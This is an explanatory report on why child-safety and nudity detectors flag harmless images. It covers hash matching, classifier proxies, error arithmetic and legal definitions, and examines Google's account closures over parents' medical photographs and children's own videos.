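# Harmless images that child-safety and nudity detectors wrongly flag, and what the errors show about what the detectors learned

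## How the detectors work and what it means to rely on a proxy

Large online services use software to scan the photographs and videos that users upload for images that break the service's rules or the criminal law. A social network that bans bare breasts or genitals uses a nudity detector to remove pictures or limit who can see them. Other detectors look for child sexual abuse material (CSAM), meaning images or video of the sexual abuse or exploitation of a child. Both kinds of detector sometimes flag images that do not belong to the category they are meant to find, which are called false positives. Examples include pictures of breastfeeding, photographs taken for a doctor, family snapshots, people in costume and adults who look young.

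False positives can seriously harm the people who took the pictures. They are also among the few visible signs of what a detector learned in training. Hardly anybody outside a few companies and child-protection bodies may lawfully hold the images needed to test a CSAM detector properly, so outsiders mostly have to infer what it learned from the mistakes that become public.

### Hash matching and classifiers

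Hash matching is the older and simpler method. A program computes a short code, called a hash, from each image and compares it with the hashes of images that trained people have confirmed as illegal. *Integrity Case Study*, a guide by Chaudhuri, Wimmer and colleagues for people who work on platform safety, lists Microsoft's PhotoDNA and Meta's PDQ among the common tools. These tools compute the hash from how the image looks, so a resized copy has a hash close to the original's.

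Hash matching does not judge what a picture shows. If somebody put the hash of a teapot photograph on the list, the program would flag that photograph just as reliably. Hash matching therefore cannot find a new photograph that nobody has catalogued. When it flags a harmless image, either two different pictures happen to have nearly the same code or somebody put a bad entry on the list. Jasper (2022), then Google's head of trust and safety operations, writes in *How we detect, remove and report child sexual abuse material* that Google guards against bad entries by checking every hash it receives from outside bodies before using it.

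Checking new photographs requires a classifier, which is a model that engineers train on examples. People sort a large collection of images into those that belong to the category and those that do not, and an automatic procedure adjusts the model's internal numbers until images in the category get high scores and the rest get low ones. The finished model can score any image, including one no person has ever looked at.

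A detector learns whatever patterns in the training images helped separate images in the target category from those outside it. Nobody writes the legal definition into the model, and the patterns it learns may or may not match what the law covers. Jasper describes Google's classifier as flagging new content "very similar to patterns of previously confirmed CSAM". Training determines which similarities count, and the engineers may not know which ones they are.

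The training labels are also limited because they can rest on estimates of age. Analysts at the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children (NCMEC), the US clearinghouse for reports of such material, label files by type of content and by the child's *estimated* age range, as Chaudhuri and colleagues describe. The child-safety organisation Thorn trains its classifiers on data from NCMEC. Police have identified some of the children, so their true ages are known. For the rest, a model trained on such labels presumably learns to reproduce analysts' age estimates.

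According to Jasper, about 90 percent of the imagery Google reports matches already known material, so finding it does not depend on a classifier. In the first half of 2022, Google sent NCMEC more than a million reports and suspended roughly 270,000 accounts. If reports divide the way the imagery does, which Jasper does not state, roughly 100,000 of those reports were based on images new to the system. A wrongly flagged family photograph will almost always be one of these new images.

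### One photograph from upload to report

Suppose a grandmother photographs a two-year-old in a paddling pool, and her phone copies the picture to a Google account. This example uses Google because it publishes more about its procedure than most companies do. The scores below are invented.

The system first computes the picture's hash and finds no match. A classifier then gives the picture a score between 0 and 1, say 0.83. The system flags any image that scores above a threshold set by the company, so if the threshold is 0.80, the paddling pool picture goes into a queue. Jasper writes that Google's systems recognise benign imagery, such as a child in the bathtub or the backyard, and that it "will not be flagged". That is a sensible design goal, but no score with a cut-off can guarantee it, since some harmless pictures will always score above the threshold.

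The next step is human review, which Google promises in its help pages for all newly identified CSAM before acting on it. If the reviewer sees a toddler in a paddling pool and dismisses the flag, the matter ends there, and the grandmother probably never hears of it.

If the reviewer confirms the flag, Google removes the image and sends a report to NCMEC's CyberTipline, which receives reports of suspected child exploitation from companies and the public. The report may include the image, information identifying the user or the child, and contextual data. US law requires companies to report the material once they are aware of it, though Chaudhuri and colleagues point out that no US law requires them to search for it. In 2024, only 296 of the more than 1,900 services registered with the CyberTipline sent any reports.

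Google may also examine the rest of the account. Its help pages describe graded penalties: an educational warning, restricted access to some products, or the loss of the whole account. Users can appeal a disabled account, and reviewers will consider an appeal at most twice.

NCMEC evaluates the report and may pass it to the police, who decide whether to investigate. In 2024 the CyberTipline received 20.5 million reports containing 62.9 million files, and NCMEC identified more than 51,000 of those reports as urgent or as involving a child in imminent danger.

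The results of human review also feed back into hash matching. According to a separate Google Q&A page, when the company's specialists confirm new CSAM, its hashes are added to those used to detect known material, and Google shares millions of hashes with other services through NCMEC. A reviewer's mistake could therefore, in principle, turn a classifier's false positive into a "known" image that hash matching then finds elsewhere. Google describes independent quality checks on its hash database that are meant to prevent such errors.

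For adult nudity the chain is shorter. The service removes or restricts the picture and perhaps penalises the account, but nothing goes to NCMEC.

### Counting the errors

Companies often describe their detectors as accurate, but "accurate" can refer to several different quantities. In a hypothetical month, a service scores one million new images, 200 of which are CSAM.

| | Really CSAM | Not CSAM | Total |
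|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Flagged | 180 | 720 | 900 |
| Not flagged | 20 | 999,080 | 999,100 |
| Total | 200 | 999,800 | 1,000,000 |

Recall is the share of images in the category that the detector correctly flags, here 180 of 200, or 90 percent. Precision is the share of flagged images that truly belong to the category, here 180 of 900, or 20 percent. The other 720 flagged images are false positives, about 0.07 percent of the images that are not CSAM.

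So the detector wrongly flags fewer than one legal image in a thousand, yet four in five of its flags are wrong. This happens because of the base rate: legal images outnumber illegal ones so heavily that even a tiny error rate among them produces more false flags than correct ones. A higher threshold might flag 150 CSAM images and 100 others, which would raise precision to 60 percent but lower recall to 75 percent. No threshold removes this trade-off unless the scores separate the two groups completely.

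If human reviewers confirm all 180 correct flags and wrongly confirm one in a hundred of the 720 harmless ones, about seven harmless images go to NCMEC along with the real ones. The precision of the *reports* is then about 96 percent. A company could fairly call that a good result, but seven families might still face investigation.

This makes the published claims hard to use. Jasper calls Google's false positive rate "incredibly low" but gives no number. The post attributes that rate to using confirmed CSAM to find "identical or similar material". This description combines hash matches with classifier flags, and a rate that pooled the two would mostly describe the hash matches. Chaudhuri and colleagues write that classifiers spot abusive content with "near-perfect precision", again without a number or a test to support the claim.

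Google's *Fighting child sexual abuse online* advertises the Content Safety API, a tool that helps other organisations prioritise unseen images for human review. It gives a hypothetical example of 100,000 suspected images, of which 7,500 are CSAM, and a reviewer who needs ten seconds for each image and can therefore check 14,400 in a week. The reviewer would find 1,070 CSAM images by working in no particular order and more than 7,000 by following the tool's ranking.

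That is a large gain for the reviewer and for the children in the pictures. Still, roughly half of the images the reviewer opens are not CSAM, even in an example Google composed to show the tool at its best. The example is hypothetical rather than measured, but it fits the arithmetic above and shows how much avoiding false reports depends on the reviewer.

### Proxies and boundary cases

Counts say how often a detector is wrong and nothing about why. For that it helps to begin with a detector nobody minds discussing.

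A hospital wants to find every photograph of a physician in its archive, and trains a classifier on pictures sorted by staff. The *intended category* is what the classifier is meant to find, in this case photographs of licensed physicians. Most physicians in the archive wear white coats, and most other people in it do not. The coat is therefore a *proxy*, a feature that usually accompanies the intended category but is not part of its definition, since a physician without a white coat is still a physician.

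Ordinary pictures can't show whether the model learned anything beyond the coat, because the coat and the profession appear together in them. Testing this requires pictures that have one without the other. A pharmacist in a white coat is a *boundary case*, because the proxy is present but the intended category is not. (The term also covers images close to the category's edge, such as a medical student a week before graduation.) If the detector's scores follow the coat, high for the pharmacist and low for the physician in the jumper, it shows *proxy reliance*.

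One flagged image of a pharmacist does not establish that. The model may have responded to a stethoscope, the corridor, or a chance feature of the lighting, and it takes deliberate tests to tell these apart.

These detectors may use bare skin as a proxy for nudity or sexual content, and small stature or a school uniform as a proxy for being under eighteen. Each proxy is reasonable, so a detector that relies on them will classify nearly all images correctly but repeatedly flag the same few kinds of harmless image.

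### Three faults that look alike from outside

When a person loses an account over an innocent photograph, at least three different things may have gone wrong, and they need different remedies.

The error may be a *misperception*, meaning that the detector got the image wrong even though a careful person could have judged it correctly from the picture alone. For example, the hospital's classifier might mistake a bathrobe for a white coat, or detect the coat but give no weight to a large badge reading "Pharmacist". Engineers can try to reduce these errors with better training examples, especially of borderline cases.

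In other cases, the image doesn't contain enough information to determine the category. A photograph of two women in identical coats can't show that one of them let her licence lapse last year, because that fact is recorded only in a register. An image also can't establish whether a person is seventeen or eighteen, and it often can't establish why it was taken. A close view of a child's skin condition may be medically necessary, but the evidence for that is in the message to the clinic. Relying on a proxy is a defect that training might fix if the image contains the information needed to determine the category. Otherwise, a detector has only proxies to use, and even a better detector will still be guessing, though more accurately.

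The remaining possibility is *failure after the flag*. The classifier may have worked as designed by sending a doubtful picture to a person for review, with the mistake coming later, in the reviewer's decision, the penalty or the appeal. Retraining the classifier will not help if a company closes an account over such a picture and refuses to reopen it after the police have found no crime.

A single case can also involve more than one fault, as arguably happened with the San Francisco father who lost his Google account over photographs meant for a doctor.

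### What the law counts

Whether a flag is false depends on the definition used, and definitions differ in a way that directly affects images of young-looking adults.

As Lee (2026) summarises it in *United States of America v. Steven Anderegg*, US federal law defines child pornography, its older term for CSAM, as the visual depiction of a minor engaging in sexually explicit conduct. For an ordinary photograph, what matters is the person's actual age. A sexual picture of an adult who could pass for fifteen is outside the definition, so flagging it as CSAM is a false positive, however understandable. Nudity alone doesn't meet the definition either, so a photo of a naked child playing in a paddling pool is also outside it.

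The European Union's *Directive 2011/93/EU* (2011) goes further, covering sexually explicit depictions of a child, meaning anyone under eighteen, and also of "any person appearing to be a child". A separate clause lets each member state decide whether its offences apply when that person was in fact eighteen or older at the time of the depiction. A picture of an adult can therefore be lawful in one member state and criminal in another, so whether a detector is wrong to flag it depends on the country, even though the image and its score are the same in both.

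The directive covers images that show sexual organs but no sexual conduct only if the depiction is "for primarily sexual purposes". This condition protects medical and family photographs, but it depends on the image's purpose, which a classifier cannot observe.

The 2011 text was still in force in late 2026. European Parliament's *Combating child sexual abuse* (2026) announced an agreement on 22 June on an updated directive to replace it. The Parliament's Civil Liberties Committee approved the deal on 4 November, according to BILL's *Combating the sexual abuse and sexual exploitation of children*, an automated legislative tracker entry that listed formal adoption as pending. After adoption, national governments would have three years to change their criminal codes, according to The Brussels Times' *EU confronts abuse with AI-focused law updates, extended justice timelines* (2026). A 2024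 working text from the Council of the EU kept the words about a person appearing to be a child and widened the clause on realistic images to include "reproductions or representations", though the final wording may differ.

A generated image of a child may not show a real child. The federal appeals court for the Seventh Circuit ruled on such a case, *Anderegg*, on 25 August 2026. Prosecutors accused a software engineer of using an image generator to make obscene pictures of children, and of possessing them, distributing them and sending them to a minor. The government conceded that the pictures showed no actual child.

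The court upheld only the dismissal of the possession charge. It relied on two Supreme Court decisions. *Stanley v. Georgia* (1969) protects the private possession of obscene material at home, and *Ashcroft v. Free Speech Coalition* (2002) rejected the government's arguments for banning virtual material. A third decision, *Osborne v. Ohio* (1990), allows a ban on possession at home when the children are real. The judges voiced some concern about these distinctions but held that only the Supreme Court could change them. In *Modifying an Obscenity Law Exception Is a Must*, Calvert (2026) has since called on the Supreme Court to clarify the law.

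Some coverage overstated the ruling's scope. Hutchinson (2026), in *Court ruling on CSAM content sparks concerns*, concluded that generating such images is not currently illegal under specific circumstances, but the charge of producing them survived in the trial court and was not part of the appeal. The case does show that whether a real child was in an image is another fact the image may not reveal. The lawfulness of keeping one at home depended on that fact, yet Lee describes generated depictions as virtually indistinguishable from those of actual children.

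A company's own rules may prohibit more than any of these laws do. According to its help pages, Google prohibits obscene cartoons of children and imagery that portrays children in a way that could result in their sexual exploitation. A detector can therefore be correct to flag a picture under the company's rules even when no one could be prosecuted for it.

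## The father whose Google account was disabled over photographs for a doctor

On a Friday night in February 2021, a father in San Francisco noticed that his toddler's penis was swollen and hurting, and took photographs with his Android phone to track it. Kashmir Hill reported his story in *A Dad Took Photos of His Naked Toddler for the Doctor* (The New York Times, 2022), which gives only his first name, Mark. His case is probably the best documented of its kind. Google's reviewers, the San Francisco police and the reporter all had access to the photographs, and they did not all reach the same conclusion.

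### From the nurse's request to the police letter

Mark's wife called an advice nurse at their health care provider to arrange an emergency consultation for the next morning, by video because it was a Saturday during the pandemic. The nurse asked for photographs for the doctor to see beforehand. Mark's wife texted a few close-ups from his phone to her iPhone and uploaded them to the provider's messaging system. In one of them, Mark's hand is visible, helping to show the swelling. The doctor diagnosed the problem and prescribed antibiotics, which soon cleared it up.

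Mark's phone had also copied the photographs to his Google account. Google says it scans only after an "affirmative action" by the user, and it counts an automatic backup as one. The classifier that Google developed in 2018 to find uncatalogued images flagged them. Hash matching could not have done so, because brand-new photographs are on nobody's list. (Some coverage blurred this: Gizmodo's *Google Flagged Parents' Photos of Sick Children as Sexual Abuse* explains Google's screening mainly through PhotoDNA, a hash-matching tool.)

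Two days after he took the pictures, Mark got a notification that Google had disabled his account over "harmful content" that might be illegal. A link led to a list of possible reasons, including child sexual abuse. Mark had once worked as an engineer on a large company's tool for taking down user-flagged videos, and he knew that such systems often have a person checking the computer's decisions. He explained his son's infection in the appeal form and assumed that this person would correct the mistake. A few days later, Google refused the appeal without further explanation.

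He had used the account since the mid-2000s. When Google disabled it, he lost his emails, his contacts and the photographs of his son's first years. His phone contract was with Google Fi, so he also lost his number. Without the number or the email address, he couldn't receive the security codes for his other accounts.

Google had also reported him. Within a week of the photographs, the San Francisco police had search warrants for his internet searches, location history, messages, and every document, photo and video he had stored with Google. Mark knew nothing about this until December 2021, when he received a letter from the police. The investigator, Nicholas Hillard, had tried to reach him earlier, but Mark's phone number and email address no longer worked.

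Hillard had closed the case. He wrote in his report that the facts did not amount to an offence and that "no crime occurred". Mark asked him to tell Google, and by Mark's account Hillard answered that there was nothing he could do. Mark then appealed to Google again, this time with the police report, and Google refused again. In early summer 2022 he received notice that Google was permanently deleting the account. He asked a lawyer about suing Google and decided it was probably not worth $7,000.

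### The Houston case, and what became of both accounts

Hill came across the other case in an online post while she was reporting Mark's. A day after Mark's troubles began, a father in Houston named Cassio photographed his toddler's genital infection because the paediatrician had asked him to. His Android phone backed the pictures up to Google Photos, and he sent them to his wife over Google's chat service. Google disabled his account while he was buying a house. When he asked his mortgage broker to switch to a new email address, the broker grew suspicious, and his estate agent had to vouch for him.

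That autumn, a Houston detective called Cassio in. Cassio showed him his messages with the paediatrician, and the police quickly cleared him. Google did not restore his account either. A customer support representative told him that sending the pictures to his wife had broken the chat service's terms, which forbid using it to exploit children.

A Google spokeswoman told the New York Times that the company stood by both decisions. According to *From 2022, on Google's Account Locking Practices*, on the technology blog Pixel Envy, Hill later confirmed that neither father got his account back, though one of them retrieved some of the data that had gone to the police. That was probably Mark, because the San Francisco police had kept the contents of his account on a thumb drive and he was trying to get a copy when Hill's report came out.

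### Lascivious exhibition and the Dost factors

Google told Gizmodo that it follows US law in defining CSAM, so its reviewers were supposed to apply the legal definition. *Brief for the United States in Opposition* (Sauer, Duva and Vickery, 2026), written for the Supreme Court in *Kroeker v. United States*, sets out that definition. Most of what federal law counts as "sexually explicit conduct" by a minor is sexual acts and abuse. The part that might apply to a medical photograph is "lascivious exhibition of the anus, genitals, or pubic area".

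A photograph of a child's genitals is therefore illegal under this clause only if the exhibition is lascivious. The statute doesn't define "lascivious", so courts give it its ordinary meaning, roughly "inciting to lust". The trial judge in *Kroeker* told the jury that not every exposure is lascivious.

Most courts consult six factors that a federal trial judge in California listed in *United States v. Dost* (Thompson, 1986). The judge had to decide whether 22 photographs of two girls, aged 14 and 10, met the definition. He held that the answer must rest on the picture's overall content and the child's age, and that not all six factors need be present. He found that all 22 photographs qualified, giving much weight to poses that children don't take up unless an adult coaches them. He also wrote that a picture might not qualify, even though a girl's genitals are visible, if she is dressed suitably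 for her age and sitting in an ordinary way.

The table applies his factors to Mark's photographs, as far as the New York Times describes them.

| Dost factor | Can a picture show it? | Mark's photographs |
|---|---|---|
| The focal point is the child's genitals or pubic area | Yes | Present, since they were close-ups |
| The setting is sexually suggestive | Yes, if the frame takes in the surroundings | A close-up shows little of the room |
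| The pose is unnatural, or the clothing inappropriate for the child's age | Often, though what looks unnatural may have an ordinary reason | Hard to judge from a close-up |
| The child is partly clothed or nude | Yes | Present |
| The picture suggests sexual coyness or willingness | Sometimes, but Thompson thought very young children incapable of coyness | Hardly applicable to a toddler |
| Somebody intended or designed the picture to elicit a sexual response | Only by inference | Absent, given the nurse's request |

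The two factors plainly present, the focal point and the nudity, would be present in any useful photograph of this complaint, because a doctor can't examine a swelling that is out of frame or under clothing. They therefore don't distinguish a medical close-up from an abusive one. The sixth factor does, but it is the hardest to see in a picture.

Judges also disagree about how much weight the sixth factor should have. In Sauer, Duva and Vickery's other *Brief for the United States in Opposition* (2026), filed in *Hutton v. United States*, the government argues that a maker's intent can be evidence of what the picture is. It quotes an earlier ruling that lasciviousness is a characteristic of "the exhibition which the photographer sets up", not of the child. Judge Graber, of the appeals court in *Hutton*, agreed with the outcome but thought that weighing a defendant's state of mind stretched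 the statute, and suggested that Congress might clarify it. An opinion in *United States v. Steen*, a 2011 Fifth Circuit case, called the sixth factor "especially troubling" and objected that many courts treat the whole list as the definition. By the count in the *Kroeker* brief, seven federal appeals courts use the factors only as an aid, four have taken no definite position, and one, in Washington D.C., has declined to adopt them.

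In *Hutton*, a man had secretly filmed a girl in a bathroom, and the dispute was whether his motive could help make footage of everyday activity criminal. Mark's case was the reverse, since the picture was explicit but his motive was innocent. Carissa Byrne Hessick, a law professor who writes about these crimes, told the New York Times that she agreed with the police that medical images do not qualify, because "There's no abuse of the child" and the photographer's purpose isn't sexual.

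*Kroeker* shows that a picture's subject may do little to settle whether it is innocent. The jury convicted a man who had received a photograph of a boy in a bathtub, although the Supreme Court has used "a harmless picture of a child in a bathtub" as its example of an innocent image. The brief describes where the picture was focused, but it also recounts the online conversation in which he had asked another user for it, which nobody could have learned about from the picture.

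### What the classifier got wrong

Hill saw Mark's photographs and wrote that the decision to flag them was understandable, since they are explicit photographs of a child's genitals. The detector therefore probably did not misperceive them. A stranger who saw them without explanation would probably describe them the same way.

It is harder to tell whether the classifier relied on a proxy. A close view of a child's genitals fits the definition of a proxy because it is common in abusive material but is not enough to make a picture abusive. The classifier evidently gave these pictures a high score, but no one outside Google knows why. The score may have depended on the nudity, the framing, the adult hand in one picture, or some similarity to the training images that no person would notice.

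The New York Times reports that Google trained the classifier on potentially illegal images found in users' accounts, and also on harmless images so that it would not flag babies in the bath or children running through sprinklers. In scenes like these, the child is usually a small part of a larger picture that includes toys or a lawn. A model would learn little from them about close-ups taken for a doctor. If Google left such close-ups out of the harmless examples, adding them might help, but the model could learn the distinction only if medical and abusive close-ups tend to look different.

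Kate Klonick, a law professor who studies content moderation, told the New York Times that the general difficulty is accounting for "things that are invisible in a photo", such as the intentions of the person who took it. It is sensible for a system that can't detect those things to pass doubtful pictures to a person, so the flag on Mark's photographs was reasonable as a request for human review.

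Google may keep imagery it has reported, without the link to the user's account, for as long as needed to improve its detection technology. If a reviewer wrongly confirms a medical photograph as abuse, it could in principle become a training example, and a later version of the classifier would then be more likely to flag another parent's picture. Nobody has shown that this happened to Mark's photographs. His wife had a similar worry about hash matching. When she learned that NCMEC adds new abusive images to the database it shares with companies, she deleted the photographs from her iPhone in case Apple flagged her too.

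### No rash or redness

Human moderators then decided that both fathers' images broke Google's rules, according to a follow-up report by Hill that Pixel Envy quotes. Explaining the decision on Mark's photographs, Claire Lilley, Google's head of child safety operations, told the New York Times that the reviewers had not detected a rash or redness. She also said that Google had consulted paediatricians to help its reviewers understand conditions that might appear in medical pictures. Google told Gizmodo that the aim was to identify users who "may be seeking medical advice".

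Like the classifier, the reviewers needed to know why somebody had taken the pictures but couldn't see that, so they apparently looked for a visible symptom instead. A visible symptom is a proxy for medical purpose, just as bare skin is a proxy for sexual content. The symptom and the purpose often occur together, but parents also photograph children who are in pain when there is not much to see, and they send the pictures because they can't tell whether anything is wrong. Reviewers who rely on visible symptoms will clear the parent of a child with an obvious rash but confirm the flag on a parent whose child has a complaint that is harder to see.

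Hill writes that Mark's son had a swelling. Swelling is hard to judge in a close-up without knowing what is normal for that child, and a reviewer would not know this as his father did. The doctor also had the parents' account and a video consultation. Mark used his hand to display the swelling, which may have made the photograph look worse to somebody who didn't know why the hand was there, though Lilley did not say how the reviewers saw it.

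A single remark to a journalist is limited evidence. The missing rash may have been only one of several considerations, and Lilley did not say whether the reviewers looked for it before they disabled the account or only on appeal. Still, it is the only reason concerning the photographs themselves that she is reported to have given, and consulting paediatricians about conditions that *appear* in pictures would tend to make reviewers look for visible signs of a condition. Better medical training would reduce the number of such errors, but it can't help when the camera didn't capture the condition.

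By the time of the appeals, the reviewers no longer had to depend on the picture. Mark explained the infection in his first appeal and included the police report in his second. In Houston, the messages with the paediatrician satisfied a detective. The information that settled both cases was in ordinary documents, which Google either did not ask for or did not accept.

The police, who had all the information Google held on Mark, concluded that it did not amount to abuse or exploitation. Google could answer that the police were deciding a different question, since a prosecutor must prove every element of a crime, while a company may remove a user on less evidence and for breaking stricter rules. That answer carries little weight here because Google's own statement appealed to the legal definition, not to a stricter rule. A user's word that a doctor wanted the pictures proves little, but the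 police had Google's information to judge by as well.

Closing an account for good also requires more certainty than reporting a picture. Google's *What is CSAM?* says the company reports "apparent" CSAM, and a reviewer who can't tell whether a close-up is medical has some reason to let NCMEC and the police find out. Fallon McNulty, who managed NCMEC's CyberTipline, said that Google's ability to spot new images for her staff to pass on showed the system working as it should. The clearest fault in the case is that Google still deleted the account after the police had resolved the doubt that justified the report.

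Because Google refuses to accept that it made a mistake, the case may never appear in any count of mistakes. In 2021 NCMEC said it had alerted authorities to more than 4,260 potential new child victims, and the New York Times reports that the two toddlers were among them. Error rates can also miss such cases. The European Commission's *Report from the Commission to the European Parliament and the Council* (2025), which covers messaging and email services in the EU, gives Google's error rate as the share of automatically flagged items that human reviewers did not confirm. That was 18 of 1,576 items in 2023 (about 1.1 percent) and 10 of 1,834 in 2024 (about 0.5 percent). Those figures are for hash matching, and the report has none for Google's classifier. If Google measured its classifier the same way, Mark's photographs would count as correct detections, because the reviewers confirmed them.

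### The video from six months earlier

Lilley told the New York Times that reviewers who went through the rest of Mark's account found a video, made six months before the photographs, that the company also objected to. It showed a young child in bed with a naked woman. Mark could not recall the video and could no longer open it. He guessed that he had filmed his wife and son on a beautiful morning, and said that it all could have been avoided if they had slept in pajamas.

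The video can't explain the original flag, because Google found it afterwards. It may have influenced the police investigation, since the search related to "child exploitation videos", though that could be a stock phrase. Hillard had the contents of the account and still found no crime.

Lilley's description of the video mentions a naked adult, a child and a bed, but nothing that amounts to sexually explicit conduct by a child. Thompson's second factor covers places "generally associated with sexual activity", and a bed is one, but toddlers also climb into bed with their parents. The description may leave something out, and few people outside Google and the police can have seen the recording. From what is public, though, the video looks like another boundary case, which people rather than a classifier may have misjudged.

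The second item is also weaker corroboration than it sounds. Reviewers had searched an account holding more than a decade of material, and a family that is relaxed about nudity will have taken more than one picture that a suspicious stranger could misread. A second ambiguous item strengthens the case against a father only to the extent that such items are rarer in innocent families' accounts than in abusers'. Google has not offered any figures on that, and they would be very hard to get.

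### The criticism

The day after Hill's report, the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital civil liberties group, said that both Google's software and its employees had failed. The criticism of the employees seems right. If Hill's description of the photographs is accurate, though, the criticism of the software is too strong, because a classifier can't be expected to infer from a close-up that a nurse had asked for it.

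EFF also noticed that Google had accused the two fathers within a day of each other, which may have been a coincidence or the result of a temporary flaw in the software or the human review. Google disabled more than 270,000 accounts over child sexual abuse material in 2021, or about 740 a day. If even a small share of those belonged to parents with medical photographs, two cases within a day would not be unusual, but a temporary flaw is more plausible if such errors were very rare. A more ordinary explanation is the pandemic, when doctors were seeing patients by video and more parents than usual were photographing their children for them.

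Nobody outside Google knows how many such cases there are. EFF thought there could be hundreds or thousands, and its technologist Jon Callas pointed out that most people wrongly accused of this would not want to publicise it, which is a good reason to expect hidden cases. EFF also cites figures from other companies, but they don't show how many people have been wrongly accused in this way. LinkedIn confirmed CSAM in only 31 of 75 accounts that it had reported to EU authorities, but those reports came from matches with known files. A Facebook study of 150 reported accounts found that 75 percent had shared material without malice, for instance out of outrage or poor humour, but this describes people's motives rather than wrongly flagged pictures.

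Techdirt's *Horrifying*, a commentary from a technology policy site, calls Google's refusal to restore the account after police had cleared the father "totally rational". Politicians and the press regularly accuse large companies of doing too little about CSAM, so restoring one account that later proves to belong to an abuser would hurt Google far more than wrongly closing many. Hessick also suspected that refusing service was easier than working out which photographs of children are appropriate. Both are outsiders guessing at motives, but the incentive they describe is real, and it applies to reviewers and appeals staff as much as to whoever sets the classifier's threshold.

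Suzanne Haney, who chaired the American Academy of Pediatrics' council on child abuse and neglect, applauded Google's efforts. She advised parents not to photograph their children's genitals even when a doctor asks, and if they must, to keep the pictures out of the cloud and delete them immediately. She thought most physicians were probably unaware of the risk they were asking parents to take.

### Appeals after 2022

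Two months after Hill's report, Jasper announced that Google would give more detailed reasons for suspending accounts and let people who appealed submit more context, including documents from independent professionals or the police. These changes closely match the problems in the Houston and San Francisco cases. But Mark had already sent Google a police report, and no reviewer had given it weight. Jasper did not say in the announcement how much weight Google would give such documents.

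Hill's follow-up in December 2022 suggested that press attention still mattered. Michael Tsai's blog post *Google Changes Appeals Process for Suspected Child Abuse Images* (2023) quotes her report on a Colorado mother who waited four months to get her account back. Google reinstated it after the newspaper raised the case, without telling her. In the later Watkins case, Google also restored an account a day after a reporter asked about it, the NZ Herald reported. Reporters mostly know about the cases brought to them, however, and press attention did not help Mark or Cassio.

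The only systematic numbers come from the European Commission, and they too cover only messaging and email services in the EU. Google received 297 appeals against suspended accounts in 2023 and reinstated 10 of them, or 3.4 percent. In 2024 it reinstated 19 of 216, or 8.8 percent. The rise may mean that Google now corrects more of its mistakes, but the numbers are small. Both years also fall after the changes, so comparing them can't show whether the changes made a difference. The low rate of reinstatement could mean that nearly all the suspensions were justified, or that reviewers usually upheld their colleagues' decisions.

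Under the current rules, Google allows at most two appeals, and the user can add information to the second. Mark appealed within days and again ten months later, after the police letter. A parent in his position today who used both appeals before hearing from the police could not appeal again when the report arrived.

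## Family photographs and children's own videos flagged as abuse

Mark and Cassio had taken their photographs for a doctor, but nobody could tell that from the pictures alone. In two other cases, a child had used the camera while playing around.

### Two videos that children made

In September 2023 a seven-year-old boy in New South Wales, Australia, filmed his own bottom after a classmate dared him to make a "nudie video". He uploaded it to YouTube from a tablet that used his mother's Google account. He and his twin brother normally posted silly dances. According to a New York Times report republished by the NZ Herald, YouTube's software flagged the video within minutes as possible sexual exploitation of a child. A Google employee confirmed the flag, and Google reported the video to NCMEC. The boy's mother, Jennifer Watkins, has never seen the video.

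Google locked Watkins out of her email, her documents and more than ten years of photographs. She works in medicine and could no longer read messages about her shifts. She appealed, explaining that her sons had uploaded the video and thought "butts are funny". Google rejected that appeal and her later ones. Because she paid for her account, she could also write to customer service agents, who told her that the video broke the rules even if it was a child's oblivious act.

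The Colorado mother who waited four months for her account in 2022 had a similar story. Her nine-year-old had used her old smartphone to upload a short YouTube video of himself dancing naked, according to the New York Times extracts on Michael Tsai's blog. Google told her only that her YouTube account contained harmful content that might be illegal, and she didn't find out what had happened until her son confessed weeks later. By 2023 Google had begun to give more specific reasons, so Watkins knew that the accusation was child exploitation, but this did not help her appeals.

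In both cases a child was unclothed, and the software doesn't seem to have misidentified what was shown. Whether the flag was false depends on what the category is supposed to cover.

Under the US legal definition of CSAM, both flags look like false positives, since a joke about bottoms does not resemble a "lascivious exhibition". Bare skin would then be only a proxy for CSAM. But YouTube's rule is broader than the law. Its *Child safety policy* currently forbids "minor nudity posted with comedic intent" and lists it under the sexualisation of minors. The Watkins video fits that description almost exactly, so the flag was correct under YouTube's rule, which makes nudity part of the category itself.

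A company may reasonably keep naked children off a public video site, even when the video is a joke. It is harder to defend Google's decision to enforce that broad rule with penalties suited to the narrow one. YouTube tells users that a first violation will probably bring a warning and no penalty, but that it may close an account after a single case of "severe abuse". Watkins wondered why she had not received a warning. Google responded to her son's video with the penalty meant for severe abuse, and that penalty extended far beyond YouTube, which she did not use.

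When Google restored Watkins's account, a day after the reporter's inquiry, it said it understood that "the violative content was not uploaded maliciously". Google still held that the video broke its rules and had changed its mind only about the family. In her first appeal, Watkins had already told Google who uploaded the video. The mistake came after the video was flagged, so a more accurate classifier would not have prevented it.

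### Innocent pictures in offenders' collections

The best reason for a wide rule is that a picture taken innocently can still cause harm later. Dave Willner, a Stanford University fellow who has worked in trust and safety at big technology companies, told the New York Times that offenders share or collect "images that parents took innocuously" because they want to see naked children.

If Willner is right, the parent's purpose is a poor test of whether a picture may stay online, since the parent doesn't control what others do with it. A rule against child nudity would also make a detector's task much easier, because nudity can usually be identified from an image alone, while abuse often can't.

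Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, removes even non-sexualised child nudity for much the same reason. Its *Community Standards Enforcement Report* says the rule is meant "to reduce the potential for abuse of the content by others".

The argument is strongest where strangers can find the picture. Hardly anyone saw the Australian boy's video, but it was open to all. A photograph that a phone copies into a parent's private storage is much harder for a collector to reach, so the argument gives less support to a nudity rule in Google Photos and does little to justify what happened over the medical photographs of 2021. Apple has resisted pressure to scan iCloud, its storage service, for such material. It pointed the New York Times to a letter expressing concern about users' privacy and reports of innocent people caught up in "dystopian dragnets".

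Offenders use private storage too, and an ordinary family picture in an offender's account may belong to a collection. In that case, the evidence is the collection rather than the picture. YouTube has a separate rule against "aggregating innocent content of minors" for sexual gratification, under which the pictures are innocent and the offence is what the collector does with them. A classifier that scores one image at a time will give the same picture the same score whether it is in a grandmother's album or an offender's folder.

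Willner's point is also weak evidence about the person who uploaded the picture. Removing the video would not have hurt Watkins, who had never wanted it online. But losing her account and being reported to NCMEC penalized her personally, and such penalties need some evidence about the person. The Facebook study that found no malice in most of a small sample of flagged users included teenagers in a relationship who had sent each other intimate pictures of themselves. A company can have good reason to remove such pictures without having any reason to treat the teenagers as predators. Meta states that it removes the content whatever the motive, but may leave the account alone if the intent does not appear malicious.

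This suggests using different standards for removing pictures and closing accounts. A public site can remove a picture for nudity alone, because the possible harm doesn't depend on the parent's intentions. Closing an account should require more than nudity and take into account who uploaded the picture and why. The standard for reporting to NCMEC falls somewhere between the two, since a report requires less certainty than closing an account.

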